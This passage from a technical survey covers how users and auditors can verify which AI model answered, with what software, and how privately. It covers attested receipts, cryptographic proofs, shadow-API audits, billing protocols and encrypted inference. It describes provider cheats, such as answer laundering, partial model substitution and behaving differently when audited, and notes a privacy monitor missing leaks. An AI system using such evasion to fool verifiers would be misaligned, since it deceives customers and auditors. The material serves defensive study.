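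NVIDIA, which sells the chips, measured a loss of 1.0–7.5% on its B300 system. The table shows the figures from Wang and colleagues converted to the usual definition.

| Source | Hardware | Model and conditions | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200 GPUs, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned, long answers | about 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 GPUs, Intel TDX | the same | about 3% |
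| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 GPU, Intel TDX | standard SGLang | 35–39% |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300, Intel TDX | Qwen3.5-397B, 4–256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 GPU, Intel TDX | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, steady load | about 10–17% |

A provider with new hardware and engineers who know how to tune it can probably expect to lose a few per cent of performance. These figures exclude attestation, which usually happens once, at start-up. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that adding attestation of both processors to a protected machine did not slow its answers further.

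### The Attested Inference Receipt

An attestation report shows which software started on a machine, and a receipt describes one request. Neither contains the other's information. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), an Internet-Draft dated 5 July 2026, joins the two in one format. Tsyrulnikov works for the company Cyntrisec.

A program inside the TEE signs one receipt for each request. The receipt has 16 compulsory fields, and four of them contain the hashes that matter most:

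- The model hash covers the model's files, or a list of them with a hash for each.
- The request hash and the response hash work as they do in an ordinary receipt.
- The attestation document hash identifies the hardware's signed report. The report itself stays outside, which keeps a typical receipt under one kilobyte.

Anyone who receives an AIR receipt checks it in four layers, and rejects it at the first failure:

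1. Structure. The receipt must have the right format and name the one permitted signature method, which stops an attacker from substituting a weaker one.
2. Signature. The signature must match the public key that the checker has obtained from elsewhere.
3. Contents. Every compulsory field must be there, in the right form and length, with no unknown fields added.
4. Policy. The checker applies its own rules. It may insist on a certain model hash or its own nonce, for example, or refuse receipts that are too old or that it has already seen.

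The checking program must verify the signature before it interprets the contents, because an attacker may have written them.

A program running on an ordinary laptop, outside any TEE, could produce a receipt that passes all four layers, because none of them opens the attestation document. Tsyrulnikov calls these layers "AIR-local verification" and forbids presenting their result as evidence about hardware.

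### One receipt, field by field

Tsyrulnikov's draft includes a sample receipt for minilm-l6-v2, a small language model. With the field names written out, it looks like this:

```
issuer                       cyntrisec.com
time                         1740000000
receipt number               (16 bytes)
format                       AIR version 1
model name                   minilm-l6-v2
model version                1.0.0
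model hash                   (32 bytes)
request hash                 (32 bytes)
response hash                (32 bytes)
attestation document hash    (32 bytes)
measurements                 (three values from a Nitro Enclave)
policy version               policy-2026.02
sequence number              1
running time                 77 ms
peak memory                  0 MB
security mode                production
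```

Some of these values cannot be right. The time, given in seconds since 1970, is 19 February 2025, but the policy's name suggests that the policy dates from a year later. The model also apparently ran without using any memory. These values are surely placeholders in a test file, but the signature covers the memory figure as well as the hashes, and the receipt passes all four layers when checked with the right public key.

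Tsyrulnikov sorts the signed fields into three trust classes so that readers don't give them all the same weight. A self-asserted field is backed only by the program's own assertion. An externally corroborable field can be confirmed by someone who holds the matching item, such as the original request. An attestation-corroborable field is meaningful only after the checker has obtained the hardware's report, validated it and compared the field with it.

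Suppose a clinic used this model, kept its request and the response, and later showed the receipt to an auditor. The table lists what the clinic or the auditor could confirm.

| Field | Trust class | Who can confirm it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | Self-asserted | Nobody. The operator chooses these labels. |
| Model hash | Externally corroborable | Anyone with a trusted hash of the same files, by comparing the two |
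| Request and response hashes | Externally corroborable | The clinic, or an auditor to whom it gives the exact texts, by hashing them |
| Nonce (optional, not in the sample) | Externally corroborable | Only the party that chose it |
| Attestation document hash | Attestation-corroborable | Anyone who obtains the hardware's report, by validating and hashing it |
| Measurements | Attestation-corroborable | The same person, by comparing each value with the report |
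| Time | Self-asserted | Nobody. In a Nitro Enclave, the clock belongs to the host machine. |
| Sequence number, running time, memory | Self-asserted | Nobody |
| Security mode | Self-asserted | Nobody |

The measurements are the receipt field most easily mistaken for hardware evidence. The program copied them into the receipt and could have written anything, so the auditor has to get the hardware's own report and compare its values with those in the receipt byte for byte.

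Anyone can check the model hash for an open model by downloading its files and hashing them. If the model is secret, an outsider can at most see whether the provider reported the same hash before. A matching hash identifies only a set of files, so further evidence is needed to show that those files produced the answer.

The security mode field in the receipt gives no assurance, since a dishonest program would also write "production". The field lets an honest test system mark its receipts "evaluation" so that verifiers reject them. The IETF's attestation group had earlier removed a similar field from a related standard because a device's rating of its own security proves nothing.

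### Key binding

A provider could keep one properly attested machine to show auditors while serving its customers from ordinary servers. The attested machine's report is genuine, and the ordinary servers can copy the report's hash and measurements into their own receipts, which they sign with their own key. An auditor who obtains the report will find that the manufacturer's signature is valid and that the hash and measurements match, even though the TEE processed none of the customers' requests.

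Anyone who has a copy of the report in this example can present it as their own, because the report does not identify a key. Key binding solves this by adding a public key to the report. When the TEE starts, it creates a new key pair and keeps the private key in its protected memory. It passes the public key to the hardware, which includes it in the report before signing the report. The auditor can then use that public key to check the receipt's signature. The ordinary servers fail this check because their key is not in the report, and the hardware will not sign a new report that combines their key with the show machine's measurements.

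On Nitro, the report has a field that can hold the public key directly. Intel's TDX leaves room for only 64 bytes of extra data, and Tsyrulnikov wants to bind several items at once, so he hashes them together:

report data = SHA-512(label ‖ platform ‖ version ‖ connection key ‖ receipt key ‖ nonce ‖ optional evidence hash)

SHA-512 produces exactly 64 bytes. The connection key protects the link to the user, so this also ties the encrypted connection and the receipt to the same TEE. Every item either has a fixed size or comes with its length, which avoids the ambiguity in EigenAI's signatures that lets text move between prompt and answer.

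After checking the key, the auditor must confirm that the report shows debugging was off and the processor had up-to-date security fixes. The measurements must also match those of approved software, because a program that saves prompts can still get a valid report. Finally, the auditor must check that no measurements are missing. On TDX, the registers that identify the application are optional in the receipt, so an operator could include only those for the firmware and the lower layers of the system. Every value present would then match, but the auditor would learn nothing about the program that handled the request.

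Tsyrulnikov also requires the key to sign only AIR receipts, so that nobody can pass off a signature made for another purpose as a receipt.

Cyntrisec's software carries out the full check only on Nitro. Cyntrisec tested it there on an Amazon server type that has no GPU, on which nobody would run a large model. On Intel TDX, the receipt refers to a report made at start-up, but the signing key is in a different document. Tsyrulnikov does not count such receipts as hardware evidence.

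### What a bound receipt leaves open

Suppose a TEE starts on Monday with approved software, and on Thursday an attacker exploits a bug in that software and takes control of it. The attacker can then sign receipts with the right key, and those receipts refer to a genuine report, because the hardware measured the software on Monday and has not measured it since. A new report with a fresh nonce would not necessarily expose the attack, because, as Birkholz and colleagues warn, a signature can be much newer than the values it covers. Frequent restarts limit how long the attacker can keep control, but they interrupt the service.

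Tsyrulnikov draws a narrower conclusion from the same fact. A valid AIR receipt shows that a key belonging to an attested program signed the hashes in it, but not when the model ran. A program under an attacker's control could sign receipts in advance. A user can prevent this by sending a nonce with the request, since nobody can sign a nonce before it exists. An auditor who arrives a year later did not choose that nonce, so it gives them no such assurance.

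The first version of AIR also covers only the CPU. Cyntrisec produced receipts on a machine with an H100 GPU in protected mode, but the receipts contain no evidence about the GPU. This is a serious gap for large models, because the GPU handles the prompt and produces the answer. To check that the GPU was protected, a user has to obtain and verify NVIDIA's report separately. Tsyrulnikov forbids providers from suggesting that the receipt covers the GPU, and leaves a combined format to a later version.

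Finally, a receipt is reliable only if the program records what it actually did. The program chooses which bytes to hash, and the hardware doesn't check that choice. For example, a customer-service program could return a fixed refusal whenever a request contains the word "refund", without running the model. If it hashed the request, the refusal and the model's files anyway, the receipt would pass every check described so far, and someone would have to read the program to discover that the model never ran.

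A receipt tied to hardware attestation identifies the particular program behind the signature. With an ordinary receipt, which the provider signs with a key on its own servers, nobody outside knows what program that is. If the program's source is open and its build is reproducible, a researcher can examine it once on behalf of every user, which is the main advance over an ordinary receipt. If the source is secret, the receipt shows only that the same unknown program is still running.

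### Chained attestations

An AIR receipt records what went into the TEE and what came out. Many services take additional steps in between, such as checking the model's answer before releasing it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, September 2026) describes a design that attests each of these steps. It is for people who want an answer from each other's data without seeing the data. For instance, a doctor might ask whether the symptoms in another clinic's confidential notes suggest stable angina.

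Three models work inside the TEE. The main model answers the question, a second model called the monitor decides whether the answer gives away anything confidential, and if it does, a paraphraser rewrites it. Each step produces a signed statement, and the later statements include the earlier ones:

model statement = Sign(hash of the model's weights, nonce)

input statement = Sign(hash of the notes, nonce)

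answer statement = Sign(hash of [instructions, input statement, model statement, answer], nonce)

monitor statement = Sign(hash of [monitor, answer statement, verdict], nonce)

rewrite statement = Sign(hash of [paraphraser, answer statement, new text], nonce)

If the operator replaced the main model with a cheaper one, the model statement would change and the answer statement would no longer match it. If the operator swapped in a less thorough monitor, the monitor statement would identify a different program. An AIR receipt would show the question and the released text but have no separate entry for the standing instructions or the monitor's verdict. Tsyrulnikov mentions that a later version could add separate hashes for parts of the request and links between receipts.

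The chain also covers the GPU, because a verifier checks certificates from both Intel and NVIDIA. The verifier supplies the nonce, which is optional in AIR. Like AIR, Duddu and He's design creates a signing key inside the TEE, attests it once because requesting a new hardware report at every step is slow, and hashes the model's weights once at start-up. One script does the hashing for every step, so a verifier has to trust or read that script.

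When many people use the service at once, a single hardware report can cover them all. With four users, the TEE hashes each user's question and answer into values A, B, C and D, and the hardware signs

hash(hash(A ‖ B) ‖ hash(C ‖ D))

The third user receives C, D and hash(A ‖ B), which is enough to recompute the signed value without seeing anyone else's text.

Duddu and He tested a prototype on one H100 GPU with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For questions about a document, hashing and signing added 0.07–0.13% to the running time when each batch had a new hardware report, and about 0.004% when the key was inside the TEE. Hashing the weights was a one-time step that took about a minute. The privacy checks added far more time. The main model answered in two or three seconds, but the monitor took another 8.6 seconds and a rewrite took 29.4 seconds.

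The chain certifies that each step took place, but not that its result was correct. In a test where several parties compared private collections of texts, the monitor caught only 75% of the leaks from one of the three main models. For each leak the monitor missed, the TEE would have signed an authentic statement that the monitor had found nothing wrong.

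## Evidence of which model produced the response

When a provider says that model X produced a response, it may be making any of three claims. The first is that it used whatever it currently sells under the name X. The second is that it used the weights of X, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. The third and strictest is that running those weights on this request, at the advertised precision and with no steps skipped, produced exactly this text. A signed receipt supports only the first claim, so Guan does not promise that an AEX receipt identifies the weights.

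A provider can change a model's weights without changing its name, as happens with any unannounced update. It can also change the computation while using the same weights, which is harder to notice and sometimes more harmful.

### What a hash of the weights leaves open

The model hash in an AIR receipt identifies only a set of files. A dishonest operator could run a program that hashes an expensive model's files but loads a cheaper model into the GPU. Attestation rules this out if it covers the loading program and someone has checked that program's code.

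Even an honest hash describes the files on disk, and the program may change the numbers after reading them. The most familiar change is quantization, which rounds the weights so that they take up less memory and run faster. Suppose one step of a model multiplies the inputs 1, 2 and 3 by the weights 0.17, −0.48 and 0.27 and adds up the results:

0.17 − 0.96 + 0.81 = 0.02

If the program first rounds each weight to the nearest 0.05, the sum becomes

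0.15 − 1.00 + 0.75 = −0.10

The sign has flipped, but the hash of the files hasn't changed. Good quantization does far less harm than this, and many providers use it openly. But a user can't tell from the hash whether the model was quantized.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways a provider can save money without changing the model files. The provider can skip layers of the model, drop the early part of a long conversation or lower the reasoning effort. It can also let a small model draft the answer and never have the large model check the draft. An auditor would have to look for each of these in the attested code and its settings. A mismatched hash does not prove cheating, because saving identical weights in another file format also changes the hash.

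### Audits of shadow services

The best recent evidence of substitution comes from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without disclosing where they send the requests. They often operate in countries where the official service is unavailable. The study found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

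Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three popular services, 24 endpoints in all, and compared them with the official versions. They used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap, which sends chosen questions, converts the answers into a point in an abstract space, and reports the known model whose point is nearest. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the nearest model was not the advertised one. At three more, the advertised model was the nearest but still suspiciously far away.

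These 11 mismatches do not prove 11 frauds. Four of them pointed to a newer or larger model than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and such a substitution is unlikely to save money. Two services selling GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet their scores on a hard mathematics test were only 2 to 8 percentage points below those of the official GPT-5. A model that small is very unlikely to score so high. The match was also poor, at a distance of 21 to 24, compared with 13 for the official GPT-5. Perhaps the services ran another strong model that LLMmap did not cover.

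Zhang and colleagues also tested LLMmap on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three serving the claimed model and three serving a substitute. It wrongly flagged the claimed models in 3% of trials and missed the substitutes in 5%. These rates come from a handful of models, so the real error rate may be higher. The drops in quality are harder to dismiss. One service scored about 40 points below the official Gemini 2.5 Pro on the mathematics test.

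Checking that a service uses the right weights may not be enough. All three services passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, against 84% for the official version. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short. If so, the claims about the model's name and weights were true, but a customer relying on the answers would still have been badly misled.

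### Comparing answers statistically

A user with access to a trustworthy copy of the model can compare many of its answers with the provider's. A single pair proves little, because a model's answers are partly random. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) shows how to compare two collections of answers.

The tester sends the same prompts to both sides, several times each, and scores any two answers to the same prompt by the number of positions at which they agree. The test then calculates

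*D* = *S*(reference, reference) + *S*(provider, provider) − 2 × *S*(reference, provider)

where *S* is the average score for pairs drawn from the two collections named. If the collections come from the same model, answers should agree across the two about as often as within each, and *D* should be close to zero. To find out whether a given *D* is surprisingly large, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random piles many times and recalculates it. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a larger value, the test rejects the provider.

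With 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, the test detected a typical quantized or watermarked model 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied a stricter version to 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Together AI passed every test. Liang, who co-founded the company, disclosed the connection and said Together AI had no part in the work.

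Those results are now old, but the method remains in use. In Zhang and colleagues' controlled trials, it raised false alarms 4.7% of the time and missed 18.7% of the substitutes, clearly worse than LLMmap. However, it can detect changes that leave a model's identity intact. It works with models of any size because it needs only their answers, though a closed model's owner has to supply the reference. A failed test does not show what the provider changed, and a passed test shows little if the provider recognised it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that dishonest providers may recognise tests, or mix a few substituted answers in with many real ones.

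### Running the model again

A second party with the same weights can check the response more directly by repeating the computation, but machines that run the model correctly can still get different results. GPUs round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three digits of precision, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling.

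These differences are tiny, but they can change which token (a word or part of a word) a model picks when two candidates have almost the same score. The model chooses each later token based on the text so far, so the rest of the answer can differ too. Comparing two independently generated answers would therefore wrongly flag many honest providers as dishonest.

The checker feeds the provider's finished answer into the model, rather than generating a new one, and compares the model's internal values at each position, allowing for small deviations. This is also much faster, because a model can process a known text all at once.

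In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider attaches a compact summary of the model's internal values, and the checker recomputes the values and looks for a close match. The summary takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the values themselves in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. *TOPLOC* reports that the method made no errors in tests with altered models, prompts and precision, even when the provider and the checker used different types of GPU.

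That perfect record covers the cheats the testers tried. Song describes a cheat called laundering, in which the provider writes the answer with a cheaper model, then runs the real model once over the finished text. The internal values would then be genuine, although the real model chose none of the words. To catch this, the checker must also test whether the real model would have picked those tokens. DiFR, a later method, does this by having the checker reuse the provider's random seed, the number that determines its random choices. With the same seed, an honest provider could usually have picked only one token at each position.

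Song points out that checkers using TOPLOC or DiFR need the weights, the full text of the request and, for DiFR, the seed. An ordinary customer of a closed model doesn't have the weights, so these methods suit open models, or closed models checked by an auditor whom the company trusts with its weights and the user trusts with the conversation.

Verde has several providers run the same request. If they disagree, a referee settles it by recomputing the disputed work. Verde fails if all the providers cheat in the same way, and it requires them to perform additions in the same order.

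### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof of inference lets someone without the weights check that a particular set of weights produced a response. The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of hash that fixes the weights without revealing them. After answering a request, the provider commits to the intermediate results and produces a proof that every step follows from the one before. The checker needs only the commitment, the request, the response and the proof. A proof that reveals nothing else about the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof.

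Checking a proof can take far less work than repeating the computation. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and there is a shortcut for checking a multiplication. Suppose a provider claims that

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8] and A × B = [19 22; 43 51]

where a semicolon starts a new row. The last number should be 50. The checker picks a random column of numbers, say (1, 2), and multiplies B by it to get (17, 23), then A by that to get (63, 143). Multiplying the claimed answer by (1, 2) gives (63, 145), so the claim is false. For a grid with a thousand rows and columns, this takes a few million multiplications instead of a billion. If the checker draws from billions of possible numbers, a false answer has almost no chance of passing. Modern proof systems extend this idea to whole models, use lookup tables for steps that are not multiplication, and derive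 the random numbers from a hash of the provider's commitments, so that the provider cannot choose convenient ones.

Until recently, these proofs were impractically slow for large models. In 2025, *TOPLOC* estimated that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days. zkLLM, the leading system of 2024, handled models of up to 13 billion parameters. The latest systems are much faster.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes the largest demonstration so far. Anthropic and several partners built FlashProve and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. One H100 GPU proved about 110 tokens a second. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long as processing the same text without a proof, and 94 times as long under the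 heaviest load. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model. FlashProve is therefore more than 5,000 times faster.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved that answers came from a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token. Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens, compared with 1,024 for FlashProve, and costs about 6 cents for a 4,096-token request. Its proofs also cover the random choice of words, using a seed that depends on the user's nonce. However, the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Sable suits only open models for now.

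| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | about 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 requests | 19 MB | 17–21 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 s | 8 MB | 0.01 s |

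FlashProve and Sable both prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary GPU arithmetic varies with the order of additions. This version writes slightly different text. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version and the original preferred different tokens at 6.8% of positions in one sample of text and 9.4% in another. If such disagreements were independent, the chance of 100 tokens in a row agreeing would be at most

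0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009

As expected, none of 192 ordinary answers matched the whole-number model throughout, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. A provider that wants to prove its answers this way has to serve the whole-number model to its customers. With Sable, this lowered two other models' scores on two standard tests by up to 1.7 percentage points, a modest loss but larger than that from common forms of 8-bit quantization.

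Song's FlashProve-Next, which is not an Anthropic project despite its name, avoids this problem by proving only random samples of the ordinary computation, with an allowance for rounding. If a fraction *σ* of the work is bad and the proof samples *k* pieces, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − *σ*)ᵏ

By default, the system guarantees detection only when at least half of the work, or half of the tokens, is bad. A provider could skip just under half of the work on every response and still pass. Stricter settings are available but add more overhead. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) goes further in trading detection for lower overhead. The provider commits to all the intermediate values, then reveals only the values and weights along randomly chosen paths through the model. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds,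 but a provider that altered only a few values would probably escape detection.

None of these systems is ready for someone who wants proof of a closed model's answers today. FlashProve is a research prototype, and Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services. The startup Attestable advertises proofs with a 16,000-token window, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the company labels its speed figures as alpha results, and Infobae reports that the company has not published its code.

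A proof also ties a response to a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, but it doesn't show which named model those weights belong to. For an open model, anyone can check this by recomputing the commitment. For a closed model, users have to trust the owner's statement that the commitment belongs to model X, though an outside evaluator could confirm that customers are getting the same weights it tested.

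### Counting tokens for the bill

Providers charge by the token, and a customer often cannot check the count. Many models generate long chains of reasoning that the customer pays for but never sees. An agent may also make dozens of calls through a router, and the customer receives only a total.

A router can overcharge a customer even when every call has a signed receipt. For example, if an agent makes one call costing $0.40 and another costing $0.02, the router could bill for the first call twice and leave out the second. Every receipt on the bill would be genuine and the total would be added correctly, but the customer would pay $0.80 instead of $0.42.

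*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol called TokenProv to prevent this. The customer signs a spending limit and a list of permitted models. Each call gets its own number, and whenever one party passes the call to the next, both sign a record of the handover. An auditor requires exactly one receipt for every call that a provider accepted, and none for any other number. In the example, the duplicated receipt fails this test. The provider of the cheaper call can expose the omission by sending its handover record directly to the auditor, and has a good reason to do so if it wasn't paid.

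The auditor also has to know that the token counts are right. TokenProv separates five kinds of tokens because they often have different prices: those the model read afresh, read from a cache, wrote to a cache, used for hidden reasoning, and returned as the answer. The provider shows that the counts belong to that run with either an attested TEE or a cryptographic proof, which it can postpone until someone asks for an audit. In a test with eight calls, postponing the proofs cut the delay from 1.2 seconds to about 9 milliseconds.

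In another test, the auditor rejected all 1,600 fraudulent bills and records that Du and colleagues submitted with valid signatures. With TokenProv, the service ran at 94–107% of its normal speed, but that measurement used receipts that the provider had only signed, so the customer must still trust the provider's count of hidden tokens. The auditor also cannot detect a call if nobody submits a record of it.

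### A cheaper model on one request in twenty

Suppose a provider sells model X but sends 5% of requests, chosen at random, to a cheaper model. Any method that can judge a single response reliably has to wait only until a substituted response turns up. The chance that at least one has turned up after *n* requests is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance that at least one response has been substituted passes 50% at the 14th request and 95% at the 59th. A user who demands a full proof with every response, or a receipt from attested hardware that covers the loading code and the GPU, would notice the first substituted response because the evidence would be missing or wrong. Recomputing every response would reveal the substitution about as quickly. An auditor who recomputes only one response in a hundred would need about 6,000 requests to have a 95% chance of catching one.

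Fingerprinting would almost certainly fail. The cheaper model would answer about one of the 24 LLMmap questions, and the chance that it answers more than half is less than one in ten billion. The statistical test is also weaker when few answers come from the cheaper model. If a fraction *ε* of the answers come from another model, the expected value of *D* is *ε*² times its value for a complete swap, or 1/400 of that value when *ε* = 0.05. The random noise in *D* shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of answers, so the tester needs about 400 times as many. If detecting a complete swap takes 250 answers, detecting this partial swap would take around 100,000.

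| Method | Requests for a 95% chance of noticing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary signed receipt that names the model | never |
| LLMmap fingerprint | practically never |
| Model equality testing | around 100,000 |
| Recomputing 1% of responses | about 6,000 |
| Recomputing every response | 59 |
| Proof or attested receipt with every response | 59 |
| Proof that checks one token per response | 199, if the cheaper model picks the same token 70% of the time |

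The last row matters because FlashProve's main benchmark checked only one token per request. Two good models often agree on the next token, so a substituted answer can pass a one-token check. FlashProve can also check every token, which Ticong reports made no measurable difference to FlashProve's speed.

False alarms increase the number of requests that recomputation needs to detect cheating. If the check wrongly flags 1% of honest responses, an honest provider has a 45% chance of at least one alarm in 59 requests, so a single alarm is not enough to accuse a provider of cheating. The difference is clear after 200 requests, when the honest provider would have about two alarms and the cheating one about twelve.

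A real provider would probably send easy requests to the cheaper model rather than choose requests at random, because this would save more money and draw fewer complaints. An audit made up of hard questions would then miss the substitution. The provider could also use the promised model whenever it knew it was being audited. An auditor who cannot check every response should therefore sample customers' real requests, and choose the sample only after the provider has answered them.

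## Keeping requests unreadable to the provider

An auditor who samples customers' real requests has to read them, but many customers don't want their requests read. A hospital that sends patient notes to a model, for example, wants nobody at the provider to see them. Receipts and proofs of inference concern integrity (nobody altered the text or swapped the model), not confidentiality (nobody else read the text). Reading text doesn't change its hash, so every receipt remains valid even if an engineer reads patient notes in a log.

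In private inference, the user's program encrypts the request so that only an attested TEE can decrypt it, and the TEE encrypts the response before sending it back. An ordinary encrypted connection ends at the provider's front end, where Dragos suspects the largest theft took place. If the encryption had continued into a TEE, an intruder at the front end would have copied only unreadable data.

### One private request, step by step

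*OpenPcc* (2026) describes a prototype that runs Llama-3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on an Intel processor with TDX and one H100 GPU. A request goes through four steps:

1. The user's program, called the client, asks for evidence. An Intel service examines the reports from the CPU and the GPU and signs one token that covers both and commits to the TEE's public key.
2. The client checks the signature, the measurements and the key binding. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
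3. The client encrypts the request and sends it through a gateway, which can read only the label that says which machine should receive it.
4. The TEE decrypts the request, runs the model, encrypts the response and erases its working data. That includes the KV cache, the intermediate values a model stores about the text so far, from which researchers have reconstructed prompts.

The client and the TEE need a shared secret key that the gateway cannot learn, even though every message between them passes through it. They use a method called Diffie–Hellman, which also works with tiny numbers. Everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. The TEE picks the secret number 9, raises 5 to that power and publishes the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 11. The client picks the secret number 3 and publishes 10 in the same way. Each side then raises the other's public number to its own secret power:

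client: 11³ = 1,331 = 57 × 23 + 20

TEE: 10⁹ = 43,478,260 × 23 + 20

Both get 20, which becomes the key. The gateway has seen 10 and 11 but neither secret number. It could try every possibility with numbers this small, so the prototype uses an elliptic-curve version with 384-bit keys.

A router can choose a provider for an encrypted request if the model's name is left unencrypted. But if the router decrypts the request and opens its own private session with the provider, the router becomes the client and can read everything.

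### What the prototype's protection costs

The full hardware check took about two seconds, too long to repeat before every answer, so the client reuses each token until it expires after five minutes. If *N* requests share a token, the average cost of checking, in milliseconds, is

2,032 ÷ *N* + 1.53

where 1.53 is the time the client needs for its own checks. At the prototype's speed, one user could receive about 200 short answers in five minutes, which brings the cost down to about 12 milliseconds each.

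*OpenPcc* compares the protected service with the same gateway and model running unprotected. Across 16 combinations of prompt length and load, the median delay before the first word rose by 6.73%, and the rest of the answer arrived 3.78% more slowly. In the worst case, the first word took 28.9% longer to arrive. This happened with a very short prompt and one request at a time, when the model had little work to do.

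These figures exclude the gateway's overhead, since both versions had one. With 64 long requests at once, the gateway cut the speed of each answer from 63 tokens a second to 26, even without protection. A commercial service could presumably package its messages more efficiently. But the tests did not include a relay to hide the user's address, because the prototype doesn't have one yet.

### Hiding who is asking

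Encryption hides the text of a request, but the provider still sees the user's IP address and usually an account name. If a law firm's merger team sends forty long requests in one night, that pattern alone could interest a rival's shareholders.

A relay is a server, run by a separate company, that hides users' addresses from the provider by forwarding their encrypted requests under its own address. The relay can identify the user but can't read the request, which the provider's TEE decrypts without receiving the user's address. Apple sends its private requests through such a relay, and The Hacker News' *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'* (2025) reports that Google does too. This protection fails if the relay's operator and the provider compare their records, or if the provider gives each user a different public key, because the key then identifies the user. Clients therefore need a way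 to confirm that everyone is getting the same keys, such as a public log.

The provider also wants to know that the user has a right to use the service. An unlinkable credential proves this without revealing which customer is asking, and one way to make it is a blind signature. Suppose that the provider signs with the small RSA key from the earlier example, with public numbers 33 and 3 and secret number 7. A subscriber's program picks the number 2 as its token and disguises it with a random number, 5:

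2 × 5³ = 250 = 7 × 33 + 19

The program logs in to the subscriber's account and sends 19. The provider confirms that the account is in good standing and signs 19, which gives 13. The program then removes the disguise by finding the number that leaves 13 when multiplied by 5:

5 × 29 = 145 = 4 × 33 + 13

The result, 29, is a valid signature on 2. Later the program sends a request through the relay with the pair (2, 29) and no account name. The provider can check the signature, but it had previously seen only 19 and 13. With numbers of realistic size, the token could have come from any account for which the provider signed something.

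Anonymity also limits the damage if an attacker takes over one machine. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* makes "non-targetability" a basic requirement, so that an attacker cannot go after the data of chosen users. Suppose that an attacker controls one machine in a thousand and each request goes to a machine at random. The chance that at least one of a particular user's 50 requests ends up there is

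1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If the attacker could recognise that user's requests and steer them, the chance could be close to 100%.

Payments and timing can also reveal a user's identity. *Introducing OpenPCC* (Mortensen, 2025) describes a separate project from Confident Security, with almost the same name, that specifies protections against both. However, a relay cannot hide a user's identity if the request contains their name. Anonymity is also of little use to a company that rents dedicated machines, since the provider knows who rents them.

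### The argument that nobody else can read the text

The case for private inference rests on four premises:

1. The client checks the evidence before it sends the request.
2. Only the measured code holds the key that decrypts it.
3. That code neither stores the text nor forwards it.
4. The hardware works as its maker says.

If all four are true, neither the provider's staff nor an intruder on its network can read the conversation, but if any one is false, the other three may not protect it at all.

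The client software that verifies a provider's servers often comes from the provider itself. Apple, for example, writes the iPhone software that checks whether Apple's servers can be trusted. Tinfoil, which sells private inference, advertises verification in the browser, but a browser runs whatever code a website sends it, so a hacked site could deliver a page that skips the check and still displays a green tick. A client is safer if the user installs it and others have read its code.

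The customer also has to check the attestation before sending a request. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere says every inference returns an attestation report. A report that arrives with the response is too late to protect the request. The proxy in Cohere's documentation checks the attestation before it sends anything, so customers who use it don't have this problem.

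A client can also be too lenient. The *OpenPcc* client accepts processors that Intel's service marks as out of date, even though they may lack security fixes. Its list of checks includes a fingerprint for only one piece of software on the main processor, the firmware. If that list is complete, an operator could alter the program that runs the model to save every prompt and still pass the checks.

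Key binding gives good evidence that the private key was generated inside the attested TEE, but the key's lifetime also matters. The prototype uses one key until the machine restarts, so an attacker who steals the key could decrypt any traffic they had recorded since the last restart.

The code on a server can expose prompts. Ordinary servers write them to disk for debugging, billing or crash reports. Apple therefore requires that metrics and error logs work without undermining privacy, and that staff have no special access to a running machine, even during an outage. Useful features can also reveal information. A model that searches the web has to send some words to a search engine, and a misuse filter that reports only the type of a suspected risk, as OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposes, still reveals a little.

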